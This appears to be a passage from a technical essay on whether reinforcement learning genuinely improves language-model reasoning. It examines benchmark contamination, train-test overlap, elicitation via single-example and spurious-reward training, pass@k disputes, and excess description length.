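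To find the shortcut, they copied internal activations from the RL-trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and checked how much of the improvement appeared. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to carry the recalled answer to the output. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench.

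However, their classification of leaked problems is doubtful. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, so a problem solved through better reasoning would count too. Yet the starting model scored 78% on the MATH-500 problems they counted as leaked, which suggests it had failed many of them only by chance or under particular settings. They also treat Minerva as contaminated, although the models Wu and colleagues tested could complete almost none of its problems.

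A more selective test shows roughly how much the shortcut contributes. On MATH-500, 128 problems had gone from wrong to right. A detector flagged 79 of them as likely recall, and weakening the relevant neurons in layer 19 made the model fail again on 19 of the 128. By this measure, about 15% of the newly solved problems depended on the shortcut. Others may rely on memory in ways the intervention did not block, and the share could be quite different after RL with correct rewards. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

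### Why beating the starting model is not enough

Chen and colleagues argue that leakage cannot explain the near-zero gap, because both of their trained models beat the starting model.

But RL could raise the score by making recall more reliable. Suppose the starting model has seen every problem in both splits and recalls the answer in 60% of attempts. RL rewards the attempts in which recall works, so the model learns to rely on recall, which helps equally on problems not used in RL. After RL on either split, the model might answer 80% of the test problems correctly. Both trained models would beat the starting model by 20 points and OPG would be zero, although neither had become better at reasoning.

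The near-zero gap on Llama-3-8B is better evidence because recall is less likely to explain it. Wu and colleagues found little memorisation of MATH-500 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Without the starting scores, however, we can't tell whether RL improved Llama-3-8B at all, and RL doesn't always improve Llama models. In *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.9% to 55.6% on MATH-500 with one set of training problems, but lowered it to 47.7% with another.

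### How much do the splits overlap?

Chen and colleagues infer from OPG that the splits are redundant, but researchers can measure overlap directly. An embedding model converts each problem into a list of numbers, so problems with similar meanings lie close together. A search then finds the training problems nearest to each test problem, and a person or a language model decides whether any of them is the same problem.

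*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) applied this method to MATH, with a language model as the judge. Of the 5,000 test problems, 79 (1.58%) had a rephrased version in the training set. For instance, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many are divisible by 11.

At that rate, a test split of 500 problems would contain about eight such copies. The 7B model's gain on MATH was 5.2 points, or 26 problems. Even if RL had turned all eight copies from wrong to right, they would not explain the other 18. This is the most direct evidence that near copies did not produce the MATH result, although the count depends on what the judge accepts as the same problem.

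GSM8K also contains looser copies, in which only the story and numbers change. In a test problem from the same paper, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. The method is the same, but the test answer is 50 and the training answer is 47, so memorising the training answer would not help. A model that learns the method from the training problem and applies it to the test problem has generalised, but only to a very similar problem.

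Simple text matching can miss such pairs. The two problems share 18 of their 32 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all distinct items) of 0.56, but only 17 of their 52 distinct pairs of neighbouring words, a similarity of 0.33. *Orca-Math* (2024) used a threshold of 0.5 to compare its training problems with a test set that was probably GSM8K's, and eight test questions exceeded it. When the check covered only the original problems that were expanded into the training set, seven questions exceeded the threshold, and none did when the comparison used pairs of words or longer sequences. A word-pair check with the same threshold would treat the Emil problem as new.

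Audits of MATH-500 against other training sets give very different results. *LARK* (2026) compares it with 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. It finds no exact matches and 31 pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4, only one of which reaches 0.85. *A Model Can Help Itself* combines five text checks with a review of the candidates, and counts some problems with changed numbers as matches.

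| Training problems | Test problems | What counted as a match | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH's train split | MATH's test split | judged to be a rephrasing | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| NuminaMath sample | MATH-500 | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4 | 31 pairs |
| DeepScaleR's training set | MATH-500 | five text checks and a review | 67 of 500 (13.4%) |
| OpenThoughts mathematics questions | MATH-500 | the same checks and review | 0 of 500 |

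DeepScaleR's training set has 40,315 problems and is very probably the collection that Chen and colleagues call DeepScaler. Its overlap with MATH-500 matters to anyone who trains on this set and tests on MATH-500.

*A Model Can Help Itself* also includes GRPO runs on the last two training sets in the table, so readers can see whether overlap raises the score. The figures below are pass@1 in percent. The starting scores use the best of several sampling temperatures.

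| Starting model | Benchmark | Before RL | OpenThoughts | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 50.2 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC 2023 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC 2023 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

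On MATH-500, training on DeepScaleR's problems beats training on OpenThoughts' by 4.6 points for Qwen and 7.9 for Llama. The lead is just as large on AMC 2023, where the audit found no matches with either set, so DeepScaleR's problems probably suit these competitions better for reasons other than their overlap with MATH-500. Most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 also appears after training on the set without matches, although contamination of the starting model could still contribute.

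### Similar problems without similar wording

Counts based on wording can miss problems that require the same idea. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, including 1% of its pretraining data and all the data used after pretraining. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same task as a test item, pose a more general version of it, or supply the insight needed to solve it. Every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

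The search also revealed that Olmo 3's RL training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. They have since corrected the mistake.

Spiesberger and colleagues then split benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half at a time, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They used SFT rather than RL, but their comparison between practised and unpractised problems resembles the one behind OPG. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the practised half and to 87.3% on the other. Accuracy stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related set of mystery puzzles. Training on texts that resembled MuSR problems had little effect.

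They call this shallow generalisation, because the skill carries over to other problems in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. If RL also generalises this way, OPG could be near zero even with no near copies and little transferable reasoning. The evidence for shallowness is limited, though. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so those puzzles may be too hard to reveal an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

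SFT does not always affect the two halves equally. Training on exact copies of half of MBPP added 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other. The gap between practised and new problems therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the training method. This weakens the simple contrast Chen and colleagues draw between SFT and RL.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* makes a similar comparison for RL. After RL without answer labels on a random half of MATH-500, models scored almost the same on both halves. The halves are equal in size, so extra training data can't explain the small gap, although it partly explains the gap on GSM8K. But training never used the correct answers, so the models had less opportunity to memorise them.

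### Splitting by template

If many problems in a benchmark share a structure, a random split puts some of them in both the training and test sets. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) points out this overlap in several reasoning datasets and recommends keeping all problems from the same template in one split.

The right definition of a template is not obvious. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) reduces each solution in GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged GSM8K training set, to its sequence of operations. The cookie problem, for example, becomes two multiplications followed by a division. Ten sequences cover 28.3% of the roughly 380,000 problems, and 500 cover 66.5%. By this definition, most GSM8K test problems probably share a template with a training problem. But much of what GSM8K tests is choosing the right operations for a new story, so a test problem that shares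 only its sequence of operations with a training problem is still largely new.

Generated problems can be split more cleanly into training and test sets. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a program writes school-style problems from billions of possible solution templates. It converts each template into a number and divides it by 23. Templates with a remainder below 17 go into training and the rest into testing, so no template appears in both.

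Splitting problems by template can still leak if several templates come from one original question. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, has easier and harder variants of the same 100 GSM8K questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes an analysis that split the templates into pilot and held-out sets separately at each difficulty level. As a result, most of the original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the held-out set as variants at another level. Splitting by original question instead left the main pass@1 result unchanged, but showed that a correction for pass@16 worked less well than it had first appeared to.

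Applying a template split to OPG would help to distinguish between the two interpretations of a small gap. The experimenter would train one model on templates absent from the test split and another on the test problems themselves, using the same number of problems for each. A large gap would mean that the original result depended on shared templates. If the gap stayed near zero while both models improved, RL would have taught something that works across templates.

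Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The experimenter can identify the test problems that have near copies in the train split, then score the starting model and the model trained on that split separately on those problems and on the rest. A gain that appears only on problems with near copies would be good evidence of redundancy.

### Contests held after training

New contests provide competition-level problems that the starting model can't have seen if its training ended before the contest. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training ended, and RL raised the model's score on it from 5.9% to 12.8% with one set of training problems and 14.6% with another. The audit found no AIME 2025 problems in either set. The starting score looks sound, since Wu and colleagues measured 6.9% for the same model without a chat template. Over 32 attempts, the chance of at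 least one correct answer rose from 33.3% to 46.7% or 50.0%, depending on the training set.

This is evidence of a small gain that doesn't depend on memorised problems. The pass@1 gains equal two to three problems out of 30, and a score near 10% has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of problems alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed below 1% before and after RL, so AIME 2025 is too hard to show whether that model improved.

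*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) covers more contests from 2025: AIME, two rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the Brown University contest BRUMO. Models trained with GRPO or an alternative called OAPL beat their starting model at pass@k over a wide range of *k*. On the November 2025 HMMT round, OAPL's lead over the starting model grew as *k* increased. If RL had only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find occasionally, the starting model should have caught up with more attempts.

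MathArena tests models on new contests soon after they take place, which helps identify suspiciously high scores on older ones. However, it mostly tests finished models, so its results rarely show how much RL added. Measuring that requires running the starting model on the same contest under matched conditions. Newly worded problems may also rely on old ideas, because contest authors often reuse methods from earlier years.

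### Problems with no published solution

Frontier systems now solve problems whose answers could not have leaked, because nobody knew them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He reportedly found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

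In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard the logic problem 3-SAT is (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's AI produced a separate refutation (Lance Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

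ARC-AGI-3 gives similar evidence outside mathematics. It places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Developers could have trained on similar environments during those eight months, so familiarity with the type of task may explain some of the rise.

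A system cannot produce a new proof by recalling a stored answer, so these systems clearly have abilities beyond recall. This does not show how much of that ability comes from RL, because the systems also draw on larger pretraining runs, software tools, long computations and, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician's guidance. To isolate RL's contribution, a developer would have to test the pre-RL model on the same problems, with the same tools and amount of computation. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

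## Checking whether the gain depends on the training problems

If a starting model has the ability to solve many of a benchmark's problems but often writes rambling answers, stops early or never states a final answer, RL can raise its score by making it use that ability more reliably. Researchers call this elicitation, rather than teaching the model something new.

Elicitation could make the train-split and test-split models score alike even when there are no memorised answers, leaked problems or near copies. Suppose practice on almost any mathematics problem adds 20 points. Training on either split then adds 20 points, so OPG is zero and the share of gain recovered is 100%, whatever the benchmark measures. An experimenter can check for this by training on far fewer problems, or with rewards that carry no information about the right answers, and seeing how much of the gain remains.

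### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers per copy, so the model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step.

One of the training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where pressure is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the dataset gives 12.8. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it could already solve the problem, though its answer usually didn't match the dataset's slightly wrong one.

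Training on this problem alone raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it gave 73.6%. The table compares the two for other starting models.

| Starting model | Before RL | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
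| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

The choice of training problem mattered little. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 14 problems, and 12 of them raised its MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The gain was 18 points for a problem whose answer in the dataset was wrong, and 9 points for one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward. The subject of the training problem also did not predict where the model improved. The model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on one number theory problem, and 82.3% on number theory after training on a precalculus problem. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmark, which makes them somewhat too high, but not by enough to explain gains of about 30 points.

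Much of the gain came from learning to give answers in a form the checker could read. The untrained model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore tried a format reward, which is 1 for any readable answer, right or wrong. Training on the wind problem with this reward raised the score to 65.4%, an increase equal to 80% of the gain from rewarding the dataset's answer. Training on the 1,209 problems raised it to 65.0%, or by 77% of the corresponding gain.

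Besides teaching the model to box its answers, the format reward probably taught it to carry solutions through to the end. When a second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's responses, it found one in 35.8% of them, almost exactly the official score, so the untrained model rarely reached a correct answer without boxing it.

A prompt can produce much of the same gain without any training. When the prompt included the wind problem and a solution as an example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Four standard examples from Alibaba's evaluation code raised it only to 59.2%.

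Chen and colleagues trained models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the last row of the table is closest to their case. In that row, training on one problem added 1.2 points (6 more correct answers out of 500), and training on 1,209 problems added 2.2 points (11 more). These gains are too small to show whether the number of problems mattered. It clearly did for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gained almost 14 points more from the full set than from one problem.

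Chen and colleagues' runs on smaller training sets do not settle whether the gain depends on the training problems. For the 7B model, a tenth of the train split gave nearly the whole gain on MATH and HeadQA, as elicitation predicts, but almost none of it on GSM8K. They kept the number of epochs fixed, so a tenth of the problems also meant a tenth of the updates, and the GSM8K models may have needed more updates rather than more problems. Repeating a small set until the number of updates matches the full run, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did with one problem, would separate these two effects.

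### Random and wrong rewards

The opposite experiment keeps the training problems but corrupts the rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its abstract reports the following gains on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) | Share of the gain with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
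| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 | 89% |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Chance | 21.4 | 74% |
| A readable answer | 13.8 | 47% |

These gains start from the doubtful baseline of about 49%. The format reward would have shown no gain over the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as RL with random rewards did, which also suggests that the starting score was fragile.

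*Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent drift under random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the pushes should cancel, because if a coin flip decides each reward, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. With a limit of 20% in each direction, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restrains only downward pushes, which stop counting below 0.72. For a token with probability 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, so clipping can restrain pushes in both directions. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

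One such habit in Qwen is reasoning in computer code, but other models may lack the habits that help Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards in RLVR, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The survey lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

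*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports the third explanation. It reports that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more predictable, that greater predictability alone doesn't improve scores, and that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Its training problems probably did not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but this only partly addresses the concern about contamination, because the evidence of leaks is about test problems.

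Training a model to make its outputs either more or less varied can raise its score. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 20 steps with no reward, only a term that makes its outputs more varied, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. Another group made Qwen2.5-7B's outputs less varied, and its score rose from 40.8% to 70.8%. Since opposite changes both helped this much, the models' starting scores were probably unusually easy to improve.

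Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number. With the instruction, training could still bring out useful behaviour. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their 16 repeated runs showed that results with random rewards vary enormously, so none of these gains can be reproduced reliably. But the gains do show that a rising score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned anything from the problems.

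### Practising on the test without its answers

Majority-vote rewards, which Zuo and colleagues' TTRL uses, are closer to real supervision. On the wind problem, the majority answer would be 12.7, which is more accurate than the dataset's 12.8. The method works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. If its most common answer is wrong, training reinforces that mistake.

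In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel use this method to compare models more fairly. A model that has seen many tasks like the benchmark's has an advantage over one that hasn't, even if both reason equally well. Wang and Heckel build on an idea of Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called "train before test", which gives every model practice on the task before comparing them.

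The original version used SFT for this practice, which needs suitable training data and depends heavily on it. When Wang and Heckel gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. Their own version has two stages and needs one labelled problem:

1. The model practises on that problem with ordinary correct-answer rewards for 100 epochs, which teaches it the answer format.
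2. It then practises on the benchmark's own problems with majority-vote rewards for 300 steps, with four problems per step and 32 answers to each.

Changing the labelled problem moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. The practice also made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

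Both stages can be necessary. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with votes alone gave appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses. The model earned full reward for agreeing with itself, and the easiest way to do that is to give the same diagnosis every time.

#### The split-half check

A model trained on test problems may be learning those particular problems. To check, Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH-500 into two sets of 250 problems, trained 11 models on one set and scored them on both. The models included Qwen models before and after fine-tuning and two small Llama models. Each model's two scores were nearly equal, with the held-out scores very slightly lower.

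This independent result is related to that of Chen and colleagues. When the problems are split randomly into two equal halves, the gap between the half used for training and the held-out half equals, on average, the numerator of OPG. This gap was again close to zero, in a different laboratory and with more models. If the 300 steps applied here, the amount of training was similar too, with each problem used about 4.8 times, compared with five epochs in the original experiment.

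The second stage didn't use the correct answers, but the model could still have memorised its own voted answers. It would then have scored as high on the practised half as the vote itself, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. The near-equal scores on the two halves suggest that it learned something that applied to both. The scores don't show whether this was mathematics or the habit of finishing an answer in the right form, because either would help with any MATH problem.

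#### What happens to the claimed gains

Wang and Heckel then compared starting models with versions that other groups had improved by RLVR or SFT. In published scores, the improved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, that lead almost disappeared and the original beat several of the improved versions, although the R1-Distill models kept their lead.

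The table shows their results for a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematics training, before and after another group's RL.

| Model | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.6 | 40.52 | 0.1 | 9.59 |
| After RL (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.27 | 14.7 | 12.53 |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

A score of 0.6% can hardly reflect this model's ability in mathematics, so the 49-point lead was mostly an artefact. But the RL-trained model's score also fell by almost four points. Practice is unlikely to have made the model worse, so the published and new scores probably come from different evaluation settings. That difference accounts for some of the shrinkage in the lead, but not most of it.

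Because the practice is itself RL, the shrinking lead supports only the claim that the starting model can catch up while being told almost no correct answers. In the second stage alone, it writes 38,400 answers to benchmark problems and learns from the votes. A fairer test would have the models practise on one benchmark and then compare them on another.

### The pass@k dispute

Yue and colleagues tested for elicitation differently, by giving the base model more attempts. They found that its pass@k catches up with the RL-trained model's as *k* grows, and concluded that current RLVR mainly makes sampling more efficient and does not add new ways of reasoning.

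Other papers disagree. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones. The GRPO and OAPL models in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* also kept their lead on recent contests across a wide range of *k*.

The dispute was still open in October 2026, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of evidence in one experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, after removing those that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also tested an 8B model. The "hybrid" in the table generates text with the starting model but uses the RL-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ.

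| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before RL | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| 4B, after RL | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| 4B, hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 60.96 | 67.50 |
| 8B, before RL | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 58.09 | 68.33 |
| 8B, after RL | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 60.64 | 66.82 |
| 8B, hybrid | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 64.20 | 72.50 |

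RL roughly doubled the 4B model's pass@1, but its lead was gone by 256 attempts, just as Yue and colleagues would predict.

Lucky guesses can raise scores at such large *k*, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. Models guess better than that, and a model with more varied answers has more chances to be right by luck. The untrained 4B model gave 9.4 different answers per 16 attempts, against 8.0 after RL, so luck may explain some of its catching up at large *k*. Problems that require a proof or a long expression as the answer would make a cleaner test.

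In a separate run with 16 attempts per problem, the hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, yet recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain. For the 4B pair at 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model falls just short of significance. So RL contributed useful choices, but it also narrowed the range of answers, which hid the value of those choices at large *k*.

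Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain with simpler changes. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it. Forcing the word "Wait" at set points, to imitate RL-trained models' self-checking, cut pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%. Power sampling, which favours answers to which the starting model already assigns high probability, recovered none of the gain on AIME. In the successful answers they examined, about three quarters of the tokens the hybrid borrowed were ordinary changes of wording. On hard problems, RL seems to do more than fix the format or strengthen existing preferences. It improves the model's choices at particular points, though those choices may still draw on knowledge from pretraining.

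### Where the shortcuts stop working

Most of these shortcuts first succeeded with Qwen models on mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated them with two models and added logic puzzles. They hypothesise that shortcuts work only when the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k before training.

Their most useful comparison involves SynLogic, a collection of generated puzzles of 35 types that neither model could solve at first. They also used Operation, the part of the KOR-Bench benchmark that tests newly defined operations. Both models did well on Operation at pass@k, but neither could complete a truncated Operation problem word for word, so leaked test problems probably don't explain those results. The models trained on DeepScaleR's problems for mathematics. They trained on easy SynLogic puzzles for the two logic benchmarks, except in the TTRL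 runs, which used the test problems themselves.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards, full set | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Correct rewards, one problem | 58.7 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
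| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Rewards for wrong answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Rewards for format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
| TTRL | 62.1 | 55.6 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 0.8 |

On SynLogic, training on the full set with correct rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%, while almost every shortcut left both models near zero. The format reward had no effect, so the large gain did not come from making answers readable. Training on a single randomly chosen puzzle did not produce it either. In the literature on these shortcuts, this is the best evidence that RL with correct rewards can do more than bring out an ability that is already easy to elicit.

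The MATH-500 column should be read against a higher starting score, because Hochlehnert and colleagues, using a better evaluation, measured Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% before any RL. All the shortcut results in the table are below that score, and only correct rewards on the full set took the model clearly above it. But two methods that use no correct answers also passed it clearly when trained on DeepScaleR's problems: majority-vote rewards reached 69.4%, and making the outputs less varied reached the 70.8% mentioned above. The other shortcuts may have taught the model little more than how to take the test.

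The rule about model and task also has exceptions. Wu, Wang and colleagues class Llama as a poor fit for mathematics, but TTRL raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 8.7 points, more than the 6.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, though under the rule they should have failed. Still, the main pattern holds in both model families and doesn't depend on contamination.

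They also trained a model on a single puzzle. When at least 1 of 16 attempts at the start solved the puzzle, the model mastered it within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. When all 16 attempts failed, 300 steps of training changed almost nothing.

### Counting what the model had to learn

Fast learning is a sign of elicitation, and it can be measured in bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this, called excess description length (EDL). The model goes through *n* training examples in order and predicts each answer before learning from it. The loss ℓ on an answer, in bits, is the number of bits needed to tell the model the answer, given what it already expects. Then

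EDL = [ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ] − *n* × (average loss of the final model on new examples).

The sum is the amount of information needed to tell the model all the answers while it was learning. The last term is the amount still needed for the same number of answers after training. The difference is the information the model learned that helps with new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 four-option questions. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends with a loss of 0.5 bits on new questions. Excess description length (EDL) takes the loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it, subtracts the final loss on new questions, and adds up the differences. If the model needs only ten examples to find the right behaviour, EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If its loss falls steadily over all 1,000, the difference averages 0.75 bits and EDL is 750 bits. The starting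 and final scores are the same in both cases, but the first model mostly needed to be shown which behaviour to use, while the second had to learn it. If the answers are random, the loss stays at 2 bits and EDL is zero. Memorising the training answers doesn't increase EDL, because neither loss is measured on answers the model has already trained on.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, sometimes only a few bits from one example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) varies the number of trained parameters and finds that the share of the performance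 gap recovered follows an S-shaped curve. Gains from training only 13 parameters are consistent with these results.

EDL applies to supervised learning, where there is a given answer to predict. RL has no direct equivalent, but a similar count of bits is possible for the wind problem. The untrained model gave the dataset's answer 6.3% of the time, so specifying that answer takes −log₂ 0.063, or about 4 bits. Picking the problem from a pool of 1,209 adds at most about 10 more. The 37-point gain on MATH-500 came from what the model already knew, together with practice at writing solutions to a mathematics problem, because those 14 bits can't contain enough mathematics to explain it.

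There is no agreed number of bits that separates elicitation from teaching. Format learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it produces a quick early drop in loss that can look like elicited skill. The measure is most useful for comparing two tasks with the same model, or two models on the same task.

### What elicited ability says about transfer

An elicited ability can be real and broad. Training on a single mathematics problem improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in every subject of MATH-500. Training on a geometry problem also raised its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) likewise reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. If the starting model can already reason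 about these subjects, a little practice at finishing its solutions may help with all of them.

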